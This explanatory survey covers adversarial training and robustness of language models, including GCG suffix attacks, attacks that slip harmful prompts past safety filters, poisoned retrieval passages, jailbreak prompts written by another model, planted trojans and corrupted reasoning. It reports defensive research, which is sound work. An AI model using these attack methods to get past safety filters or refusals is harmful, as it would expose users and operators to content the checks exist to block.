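Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has three features worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one feature worth 1. Multiplying each feature's worth by its task's share gives utilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18 for the common task and 0.1 for the rare one. A model with room for three features drops the rare task, and a model with room for four keeps everything. If we double the rare task's share to 20%, its utility rises to 0.2 and the common task's weakest feature falls to 0.16. The three-feature model then learns the rare task instead of that feature and does slightly worse on the common task.

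Huang and colleagues pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. In one task, the models had to learn a hidden order of 100 arbitrary tokens from examples showing which of two tokens comes first. Large models learned the tasks even when examples were rare, while small ones needed them more often. When the examples came in bursts of 100 every 100 batches, the small models improved after each burst and then lost most of the gain, because updates from ordinary text changed the same parameters. Those updates often overlapped by chance with the direction that mattered for the task in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost unrelated to it in the 1-billion-parameter model.

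With only the data changed, more frequent examples let smaller models learn the ordering task, and spreading the same number of examples evenly worked better than presenting them in bursts. On a harder task, modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), more frequent examples were not enough, and only the larger models learned to solve new cases. Size can therefore limit what a model learns from a fixed mixture of text, but changing the mixture can shift that limit. Huang and colleagues did not test typos or rewordings, so it is only a plausible guess that small models lose robustness in the same way.

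### Corrupted fine-tuning data

Changing the data can also create failures. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 instructions, with at least a quarter of the answers corrupted. When a quarter of the answers were spelled backwards, nearly all the models wrote backwards, and their accuracy fell almost to zero even after the researchers restored the output to normal order. When a quarter were swapped for answers to other questions, accuracy stayed around 80%.

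The effect of size depended on the corruption. Larger Qwen2.5 models coped better with reversed word order, scoring 51% at 3 billion parameters and 20% at half a billion. But larger models learned from false answers faster, presumably because they are generally better at learning. Earlier training also mattered. With a quarter of the answers spelled backwards, the plain version of Llama 3.2 3B kept 47% accuracy and the version already trained to follow instructions kept 0.25%, although both have the same architecture and size.

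The models were doing what they had learned from their data, and the questions never changed, so this is not quite brittleness. Scaria and colleagues did not try to repair the damaged models with clean data. They also compared the damaged models with off-the-shelf models instead of models fine-tuned on the clean answers, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the fine-tuning itself.

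## How does adversarial training work, and what does it repair?

Adversarial training searches for small changes to the training examples that raise the model's error, then trains the model on the changed examples. It can repair much of the model's brittleness to the kinds of changes it searches for, without altering the model's architecture or size and often with little loss of accuracy on unmodified examples. It does little for typos unless the search includes them. Ordinary data augmentation takes less compute and sometimes works as well.

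### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average worst-case loss:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

- *x* is an input, written as a list of numbers, and *y* is its correct answer.
- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *f*(*x*; *θ*) is its output.
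- *δ* is the perturbation, ‖*δ*‖ is its size, and *ε* is the largest size allowed.
- *ℓ* is the loss, and E is the average over the training examples.

The inner maximisation finds the most harmful permitted change to each example. The outer minimisation finds parameters that keep the loss low despite those changes. If *ε* is zero, this is ordinary training.

### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by projected gradient ascent. (The literature calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs.) For each batch of examples, the training program does the following:

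1. It starts with a small random *δ*.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to *δ*, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. It moves *δ* a short way in that direction. If *δ* is now larger than *ε* allows, the program moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection".
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times.
5. It holds *δ* fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on *x* + *δ*, often together with the loss on *x*.

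Suppose a tiny classifier gives the right answer a score of *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* and converts it to a probability in the same way as the earlier antibiotic classifier. Its current weights are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 5. For a training example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the score is 2 and the loss is 0.13. The search can change each input by up to 0.3. Lowering either input raises the loss, so the search lowers both by the full 0.3, to *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −0.1, where the score is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60.

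With a learning rate of 1, an ordinary update on the original example raises *w*₁ by 0.12 and *w*₂ by 0.02. An update on the perturbed example raises *w*₁ by 0.32 and lowers *w*₂ by 0.05, because the second input is so small that the perturbation reverses its sign. In this way, adversarial training can remove a model's reliance on weak cues like those in the data set by Tsipras and colleagues, described earlier.

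A common variant penalises the difference between the model's outputs on *x* and *x* + *δ* instead of the error on *x* + *δ*, which makes it closely related to gradient penalties. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that such regularisation usually requires less computation than adversarial training but can protect less well against targeted attacks.

### Why text is awkward

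A program can add 0.01 to the brightness of a pixel, but not to the word "ampicillin". Researchers have three main ways around this.

Adversarial training can replace whole words. If a sentence has *m* words and each has *n* possible substitutes, there are (*n* + 1)^*m* versions. With 20 words and ten substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰, so programs use shortcuts such as changing one word at a time and keeping the change that most harms the model's prediction. The model then trains on altered sentences made of real words, but the search is slow and some substitutes change the meaning.

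Researchers can instead perturb the embeddings, and PGD works on these directly because they are lists of numbers. However, the perturbed embedding usually doesn't belong to any word, and a small limit *ε* on the perturbation may exclude the embeddings of a misspelt word.

The third option is to perturb the activations in a hidden layer. This can take much less computation, because the gradient only has to be propagated from the output back to that layer. But the perturbation may create activations that no sentence could produce.

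*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared training on altered text with training on perturbed embeddings for sentiment classification. Altering the text gave better robustness, whether it was done during training or by adding altered examples beforehand. Perturbing embeddings gave better accuracy on new clean text.

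### On and off the data manifold

The same group later proposed an explanation for such differences in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025). The explanation starts from the data manifold, the region of a layer's activation space that real inputs occupy. The manifold is like a sheet of paper hanging in a room. The room has three dimensions, but two numbers locate any point on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. A perturbation can move a point along the sheet, to where another real input might be, or off the sheet, where no real input would be.

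By their account, training on off-manifold perturbations improves robustness, because ordinary training never determines what the model does there. Training on on-manifold perturbations improves generalisation (accuracy on new clean inputs), because it resembles training on additional realistic examples.

A layer's intrinsic dimension affects whether PGD finds adversarial examples on or off the data manifold. If a layer has 768 dimensions and the data vary in only 10 of them, on average about 1.3% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold. If the data vary in 100 dimensions, about 13% does. PGD's perturbations are not random, but a lower intrinsic dimension leaves more directions that lead off the manifold.

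*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is often much farther away than the first, while in many dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. If the dimension is *I*, the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/*I*, so an average of 0.1 implies about ten dimensions.

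Intrinsic dimension as a share of layer width fell with depth in BERT and RoBERTa, but rose in Llama 2 7B, two other generative language models, and three image classifiers. Because the share is highest near the input in BERT, perturbing its embeddings should produce mostly on-manifold examples. This fits the group's earlier finding that training on perturbed embeddings improved clean accuracy more, and robustness less, than training on altered text.

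The researchers then applied adversarial training at eight depths in BERT. Accuracy under attack rose with depth, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Depth and intrinsic dimension change together in BERT, so these results don't show which one matters. Results from Llama 2 7B and an image transformer help distinguish their effects, because the last layer in those models doesn't have the lowest intrinsic dimension. Adversarial training on only that layer worked no better than ordinary training.

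Other work supports only parts of this account. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues that smaller off-manifold perturbations can fool an ordinarily trained model as the gap between the data's dimension and the input's dimension grows. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites an earlier claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, or ordinary mistakes on realistic inputs. If so, training only on off-manifold perturbations would leave an important kind of failure unrepaired.

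### Training only the last layer

This account led to SMAAT (scalable manifold-aware adversarial training), which perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension, the last layer in BERT and RoBERTa. For text classification, Altinisik and colleagues took models already fine-tuned for the task and froze everything before the final classifier. They used five PGD steps to perturb the vector that summarises the text, and trained only the classifier on the result. With two classes, BERT's classifier has about 1,500 of the model's more than 100 million parameters.

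They tested the models on news topics (AG News) and on film and business reviews (IMDB and Yelp). Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks, both in per cent. FreeLB++ is an established method that perturbs embeddings.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.5 / 34.2 | 95.1 / 47.1 | 94.6 / 73.5 |
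| BERT, IMDB | 92.2 / 8.7 | 93.2 / 32.6 | 92.2 / 67.4 |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0 / 8.0 | 95.6 / 10.6 | 97.0 / 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7 / 30.5 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 94.6 / 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0 / 3.8 | 94.3 / 18.1 | 93.5 / 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9 / 15.7 | 97.0 / 39.9 | 98.0 / 82.6 |

SMAAT raised robust accuracy by 39 to 69 points and never lowered clean accuracy by more than half a point. With only 1,000 test texts per task, differences in clean accuracy of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

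Results varied more for safety filters, which are small classifiers that screen prompts for a larger model. The attack adds text to a harmful prompt to make the filter pass it. On the AdvBench data set, ordinary filters caught none of the altered prompts, while filters trained with SMAAT caught 97.5–100%. On HH-RLHF, a larger data set, SMAAT raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 96.8% for RoBERTa, but only from 26.4% to 51.6% for BERT and from 6.5% to 39.5% for DistilBERT. Accuracy on unaltered prompts barely changed on either data set.

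They also tested a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a question. When an attacker planted 50 misleading passages in the collection, the share of searches with none of them in the top ten rose from 26.1% to 85.7%. On a clean collection, the share of searches with the right passage in the top ten fell slightly, from 36.4% to 34.9%.

If these figures are right, they are strong evidence against attributing this kind of failure to the model's size or architecture. Almost the whole network stayed the same, so its activations must already have contained enough information to classify most of the attacked texts correctly.

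Adversarial training may, however, make attacks fail without removing the brittleness. Word-substitution attacks typically choose which words to change by measuring how the model's confidence shifts. If retraining pushed the classifier's probabilities very close to 0 or 1, its confidence would barely shift and the search would fail, even if the same substitutions would still fool it. Attacking the original model and then testing the retrained one on the altered texts could check for this.

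The nearest thing to such a check is AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection of altered texts, some of them written by people. On it, SMAAT raised BERT's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.1% and RoBERTa's from 27.5% to 39.6%. These gains are far smaller than those in the table above, but the tasks and alterations also differ, so this doesn't prove that the larger gains are an artefact. However, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that weak searches can make models look more robust than they are, and they allowed their own attacks up to 512 rounds of edits.

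### Training a small share of the parameters

Many developers now adapt language models by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters. In the best-known version, LoRA, the original weight matrix *W*₀ stays fixed and training learns a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + *AB*

*A* and *B* are narrow matrices. If *W*₀ is 768 × 768 and the width is 12, they together contain about 18,000 numbers, compared with 590,000 in *W*₀.

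Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combined this with adversarial training. Their basic method takes one gradient step and moves every number in the embeddings by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss. They tested it on Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, and found that it helped most when data were scarce. It raised the score of BERT with LoRA on clean questions from 91.6% to 91.8% with all the training data, and from 36.3% to 43.3% with 5% of the data.

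Another test used DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on a small part of Banking77. The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to accuracy on clean text and on text with a word replaced, deleted or swapped. BitFit trains only the constants added in each layer, and Adapter trains small extra layers.

| What training adjusts | Clean | Replaced | Deleted | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
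| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| BitFit | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Adapter | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| All parameters | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small set of trainable parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused. However, the gains were larger on clean text than on altered text in every row, so the gap between the two grew. Adversarial training made these classifiers much better overall without making them less sensitive to altered words, at least when measured in points. Perhaps it mainly helped models that had learned too little from so few examples, in which case longer ordinary training might give some of the same benefit.

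The basic method also barely helped with typos. In a task about how pairs of words are related, deleting one character cut accuracy from 89.8% to 60.7%, and adversarial training on embeddings raised accuracy with the typos only to 60.8%. The likely reason is the fragmentation described earlier. "Card" without its "a" is split into "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are much farther from the original than the perturbations used in training.

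A second version therefore searches through actual typos. For each sentence, the program picks one type of edit, such as deletion, lists every way to apply it once, and uses the gradient to estimate which result would raise the loss most. Training this way raised accuracy on sentences with a deleted character to 65.1%, and on sentences with two swapped characters from 56.8% to 62.8%. Accuracy on clean sentences stayed at about 90%, so the training recovered only 15–18% of the accuracy lost to typos.

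In this study, BERT scored 57.6% on Banking77 when training perturbed the embeddings, but only 6–7% when it perturbed the first, fifth or tenth hidden layer. This seems to contradict the SMAAT result, but SMAAT's method is very different. It starts with a finished classifier, freezes the layers below the perturbation and tunes *ε* for each task. A perturbation size that suits embeddings may be far too large or too small for a hidden layer.

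### What the search adds

Training on altered examples might help regardless of how the alterations are chosen. To show that searching for alterations that fool the model matters, researchers need to compare adversarial training with training on random alterations, with the same amount of compute for each.

In theory, searching for a harmful perturbation instead of choosing one at random should matter a great deal for embeddings. Suppose each of the *d* numbers in a sentence's embeddings can move by *ε*, and moving any one of them changes the loss at the same rate *g*. If every move raises the loss, the loss rises by about *dgε*. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the loss typically changes by only about √*d* × *gε*. A sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has *d* = 15,360, so the adversarial perturbation changes the loss about 124 times as much as a random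 one.

Cohen and colleagues compared their method with NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on 500 examples from SQuAD, where the model finds answers in a passage, and counted exactly correct answers:

| Training | Clean | Characters deleted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.0% | 51.6% | 49.3% |
| Random noise | 55.0% | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial | 57.8% | 54.1% | 51.7% |

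The search added 2–3 points, while random noise added nothing. But the deletions reduced the adversarial model's accuracy as much as they reduced the other models'. In the word-pair task, random noise did about as well on typos as adversarial perturbation of the embeddings.

A third version of the method is for models that generate text answers. GPT-5.2 writes five or ten altered versions of each training example, and the method trains the model on whichever version has the highest loss. With 200 SQuAD examples, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's clean score from 58.0% to 72.8% and its score with keyboard typos from 47.4% to 69.0%. Here brittleness did fall, since typos lowered the score by 3.8 points instead of 10.6. Random word edits (EDA) gave 59.5% on clean text and 50.1% with typos.

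It's unclear how much of this gain comes from picking the worst rewrite. GPT-5.2's rewrites include typos like those in the test and are more varied than EDA's edits, which Cohen and colleagues kept mild. None of the baselines is trained on a random choice from the same rewrites, which would isolate the effect of picking the worst.

Earlier comparisons also suggest that good data augmentation can provide much of the benefit of adversarial training. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) compared adversarial word substitution with two ordinary augmentation methods that produced about as many new examples, one of which translated sentences into another language and back. The ordinary methods could make models more robust to attack, although they sometimes reduced robustness when the data set was small. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples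 in Text Classification* (2021) used substitutions that imitate an attack without running it, and so take little computation. On Yelp, these gave more robustness than one form of adversarial training. The paper suggests this was because Yelp reviews were too easy to attack. Over a quarter of the adversarial examples differed from the original by only one or two words, which made them weak training material.

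It may be best to combine several methods of adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues combined random edits, gradient-chosen word swaps, perturbed embeddings and inserted text to train models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. They penalised the model when an edited text scored higher than the original. The combination could make a model more robust to an attack than any single method, including the one designed for that attack.

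### What it costs

The effect on clean accuracy depends on the method. In classification tests by Altinisik and colleagues, a method that trains on mixtures of synonyms lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 5.5 points, while FreeLB++ ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0. Models that write answers can lose more than FreeLB++ did in those tests. In SQuAD tests by Cohen and colleagues, FreeLB, an earlier relative of FreeLB++, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's clean score from 58.0% to 53.9%. However, FreeLB raised Llama 2 7B's score by 8.5 points on questions about tweets.

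Clean accuracy also depends on the size of the perturbation. In the basic method of Cohen and colleagues, with about 1,000 Banking77 examples, a perturbation of 0.0001 gave 72.9% clean accuracy, compared with 66.4% for ordinary LoRA. A perturbation ten times as large gave 63.0%, and one a hundred times as large gave 4.4%. They chose 0.0001 from these results, so the 72.9% may be slightly too high.

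Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass, about as much work as an ordinary training step, so training with five PGD steps takes roughly six times as much computation. The single-step method of Cohen and colleagues took 27–40% longer per batch than ordinary fine-tuning and used almost no extra memory. Choosing among GPT-5.2's rewrites took 82% longer with LoRA, not counting the time needed to write them. Cohen and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, so the faster methods could have run more steps in the same time.

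SMAAT avoids most of the extra computation because its PGD steps involve only the final layer. The 2024 version of the paper reports that it took 25–33% *of* the GPU time of standard adversarial training, but the abstract of the 2025 version says it cut GPU time *by* 25–33%, a much smaller reduction. The first figure fits the design better, since training a frozen model's last layer should take little more computation than running the model.

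## Does adversarial training carry over to new attacks, larger models and faulty reasoning?

Adversarial training protects models of all sizes against attacks similar to those in training. The protection weakens as attacks become less familiar, and it tends to weaken sooner in small models, although they gain more robustness per unit of computation. Training models on corrupted reasoning, a related method, has produced some of the largest improvements so far. Models with 1.5 billion parameters learned to recover from nearly all the errors planted in maths solutions, at least on problems they could already solve.

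### Size alone gives uneven protection

The comparisons of model size above used harmless changes such as typos, but Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how size affects resistance to deliberate attack. They used ten Pythia models, all pretrained on the same text, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the Pythia models on six classification tasks: detecting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 models did the first four.

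Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the end of the text without changing the correct answer. The strongest attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose the tokens, much as HotFlip does. The attack success rate is the share of examples the model classified correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards.

Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest model nearly every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than the one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no clear difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Accuracy on unaltered text did little to predict these differences, since even the smallest Pythia model classified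 98% of unaltered spam examples correctly.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would still refuse harmful requests under attack, and found that larger models were consistently more robust. They attribute this to the safety training that chat models receive, because larger models seem to learn more from each example.

### What adversarial training adds at each size

Howe and colleagues then trained all the Pythia models and the Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion parameters in repeated rounds. In each round, the program:

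1. attacks 200 training examples, using the current version of the model,
2. adds the results to a pool of attacked examples,
3. trains the model on 1,000 examples, a mixture of clean ones and attacked ones from the pool.

The attacks get stronger each round, because a fixed attack soon stops finding errors. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. So even a model with a few million parameters can be robust to attacks of this kind and strength.

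Adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining cut an attack's success rate against the Pythia models on spam from about 50% to less than 10%. Pythia's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, so this is equivalent to pretraining on 3 million more. For a billion-parameter model, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which one modern graphics processor could in principle do in minutes.

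Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large has to learn in a tenth of the rounds to use the same amount of computation. The larger models in these experiments did not learn that quickly. They kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

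### Attacks that were not in the training

A defence is of limited use if it works only against the attack used to build it. Howe and colleagues tested several kinds of transfer:

- **A longer search.** Models trained against 64 steps of GCG also resisted 128 steps better, at every size.
- **A weaker method.** Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that does not use gradients.
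- **A stronger method.** Training on random tokens gave small models some protection against GCG, cutting its success rate from above 95% to below 75%. Large models gained less.
- **A different position.** When the attack put its tokens nine tenths of the way through a spam example instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their protection. Small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
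- **A very different position.** When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

The results for position look like another case of shortcut learning. All the attacked examples in training had the strange tokens at the end, so a model could do well by learning to discount the last few tokens, and this rule fails when the tokens move. Small models may rely more on such simple rules. The task also matters, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, withstood attacks at the nine-tenths position on spam but not on the harder harmlessness task.

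The length of an added string seems to be less of an obstacle than its position. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that the length a model can resist grows with the square of the length used in training. Doubling the length of the training strings would then quadruple the length the model can resist.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

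Attackers can also buy more computation. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack, meaning the success rate *ρ* divided by 1 − *ρ*, rise smoothly with the computation *κ* spent on it:

*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) = *c* × *κ*^*a*

where *c* and *a* depend on the model, task and attack. If *a* is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the computation doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 2% to about 4%, or one of 50% to 67%. Larger models often had a slightly smaller *a*, so extra computation helped their attackers less.

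They also calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and if that trend continued, defending a large enough model would take less compute than attacking it. The defender already benefits from training the model only once, while the calculation counts the compute needed to attack a single input.

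When compute is the main constraint, a small model is the better choice because it needs less compute to reach a given level of robustness. A larger model learns more from the same number of attacked examples, which matters when examples are limited, perhaps because a physician has to check each one. A small model also takes less compute to attack, since every step of the search has to run the model, and it is less likely to withstand attacks that differ from those in training. It would therefore make sense to use part of a small model's training for varied attacks instead of more rounds of one attack, although Howe and colleagues did not test this.

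### Perturbing the model's activations

No list of attacks can cover failures that nobody has thought of. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* by using latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden-layer activations. Hidden layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so a small perturbation there might trigger a failure even if nobody knows which text would cause it. Some perturbed activations correspond to no possible text, so the search is broader than any search over inputs.

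Their early results on text were modest. They trained DeBERTa to recognise descriptions of people being injured and tested it on human-written adversarial examples. Perturbing the third of its 24 layers improved the overall trade-off between clean and robust performance by only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings did. They also planted trojans in Llama 2 7B, so that hidden triggers made it give set responses, and then tried to remove the trojans without using the triggers. Perturbing a hidden layer worked better than perturbing embeddings with one data set and worse with another. With some settings, both methods made the trojans harder to remove.

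Newer results on classifiers are much stronger. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the film-review task and the GCG attack in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Adversarial training on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 97 / 97 |
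| Attacked text | 100 / 58 | 96 / 35 | 100 / 19 |
| Embeddings | 98 / 8 | 97 / 35 | 98 / 19 |
| Hidden layers | 95 / 2 | 95 / 10 | 96 / 14 |
| Hidden layers, cheaper version | 98 / 15 | 98 / 26 | 94 / 33 |

Perturbing hidden layers during training protected all three models best, even though the test attack changed the text. It lowered accuracy on unattacked text by 1 to 5 points. Each training step took between a fifth and a twentieth of the computation needed to train on attacked text, although He and colleagues note that longer training on attacked text might have closed some of the gap.

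The lower-compute version keeps the model's own parameters fixed and trains a small correction to its activations. It also runs the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. These changes cut the computation per step by a further 30% on average but make the model somewhat less robust. In the Pythia model, correcting only the last token's activations left attacks succeeding 61% of the time. Correcting those of the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%, because attention carries the disturbance over from any token left uncorrected. Corrections near the model's last layer worked badly, whereas SMAAT does well by perturbing BERT's last layer, so developers probably have to find the best place to intervene by trial and error for each model.

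*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training on perturbed embeddings could help against changes to the text. It proves that larger perturbations in training lead to a better guarantee against attacks on the input, but only for a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems.

### Gaps in the training data

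Latent training still leaves models highly vulnerable to some attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested versions of Llama 3 8B that should refuse harmful requests. Latent training cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 9%, and cut the success rate of an attack that tries many random variations of the prompt from 99% to zero. But it cut the success rate of natural-sounding prompts written by another language model only from 98% to 94%.

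Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training searches for the worst case near each training example, so it gives little protection against prompts far from all of them. They used the second model to write 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful request, kept the 16 most effective, and applied adversarial training to the embeddings of those prompts. The natural-sounding prompts then succeeded 32% of the time. Training on the same prompts without the embedding search lowered that figure to 23%, but left the model vulnerable to random variations, which succeeded 88% of the time. Defending against both evidently requires training on varied examples and searching around each one.

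The 32% may be optimistic, because the same kind of generator produced both the training and test prompts, although the requests came from different collections. Like earlier methods, the training also made the model less helpful on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its helpfulness score on a test of such requests fell from 66% to 46%.

### Learning to recover from a planted error

Models that reason in writing can fail because of a mistake in the reasoning itself, and Aravindan and Kejriwal found small models especially vulnerable to planted arithmetic errors. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, tried to train this weakness away in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One model plays two roles, corrupting solutions and recovering from the corruption:

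1. The program selects maths problems that the model solves correctly four times out of four, so that later mistakes are unlikely to come from lack of ability.
2. The model writes a correct solution. The program cuts it off at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters, and sets aside the next passage, about a tenth of the solution.
3. In the corrupting role, the model edits that passage so that it reads naturally but contains a false statement, such as 10 − 1 = 8.
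4. In the solving role, the model sees the problem, the correct opening and the corrupted passage, and continues from there. Its instructions do not mention errors.
5. The program checks only the final answer. It rewards the solver if the answer is right and the corrupter if it is wrong.

Training alternates between the roles, five updates at a time, so the errors become harder to spot as the solver improves.

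This is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The program samples 64 continuations and compares each reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt has probability *p* of recovering, the chance of at least one success in a group is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴, which is 96% when *p* is 5% but only 6% when *p* is 0.1%. Li and colleagues therefore show the model both the correct and corrupted passages, have it write a short repair, and train it to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage.

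The table shows percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before and after training. GPT-5, which was not used in this training, inserted the errors for the recovery tests. The last column shows how well the model finds and explains the first mistake in a solution.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Recovery, reliably solved problems | Recovery, all problems | Finding the mistake, all problems |
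|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 59 → 70 | 12 → 96 | 10 → 79 | 5 → 44 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 68 → 72 | 14 → 99 | 10 → 80 | 6 → 47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77 → 83 | 14 → 98 | 9 → 81 | 11 → 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85 → 94 | 15 → 99 | 7 → 86 | 16 → 73 |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, so the models did not become more robust by getting worse at ordinary problems. The claim about size also looks very weak here. Larger models had their clearest advantage in recovering from errors, yet after training, the 1.5-billion-parameter models recovered almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter one on problems they could solve. Size still mattered for finding and explaining mistakes.

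The recovery scores for all problems partly overstate how well the models recover from errors. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models scored higher when given a corrupted passage than when starting from nothing (79% against 70% for R1-Distill-Qwen), probably because the correct text before the error already contained part of the solution.

### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and measured recovery on all problems. The ranges cover the four models:

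- No guidance: 20–34%
- A corrupter that does not learn: 23–40%
- Repairs written by GPT-5: 27–46%
- Errors written by GPT-5: 74–83%
- The full method: 79–86%

Training seems to need both good repairs and good errors. The repairs work best when the model writes them itself. Li and colleagues explain that the small model would rarely produce text like GPT-5's repairs, so it learns less from imitating them and its other abilities suffer more. In their tests, training on GPT-5's repairs also caused a larger drop on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The errors can come from another model, since GPT-5's worked nearly as well as those of a corrupter that kept learning. The contest between the roles may therefore matter mainly because it supplies a small model with convincing errors without help from a larger one.

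### Flawed reasoning from other models

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply a simpler method, without an adaptive corrupter, to safety, where a model should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. When they started an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning with 200 words from a less safe model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 58% to 45%.

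The RECAP method starts some of the model's reasoning traces with a flawed passage during reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, the passage comes from a model that tends to comply, and for harmless ones, from a model that refuses too much. The reward depends on the final response, so the model has to abandon the passage's reasoning to earn a high reward.

When given flawed reasoning to continue at test time, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with RECAP gave safe responses 99% of the time, compared with 79% after the same reinforcement learning without RECAP. On a set of disguised harmful requests, with no flawed reasoning supplied, the figures were 89% and 73%. The RECAP-trained model also refused fewer harmless requests and scored the same on GSM8K. RECAP worked against several attacks not used in training, including GCG. The results were similar regardless of which model family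 wrote the flawed passages.

Peng and colleagues got the best results when about half of the training prompts had a flawed opening. When every prompt had one, the model got too little practice at starting its own reasoning. Training with sound openings worked worse than training with no openings, because the model could earn its reward by continuing reasoning that was already correct.

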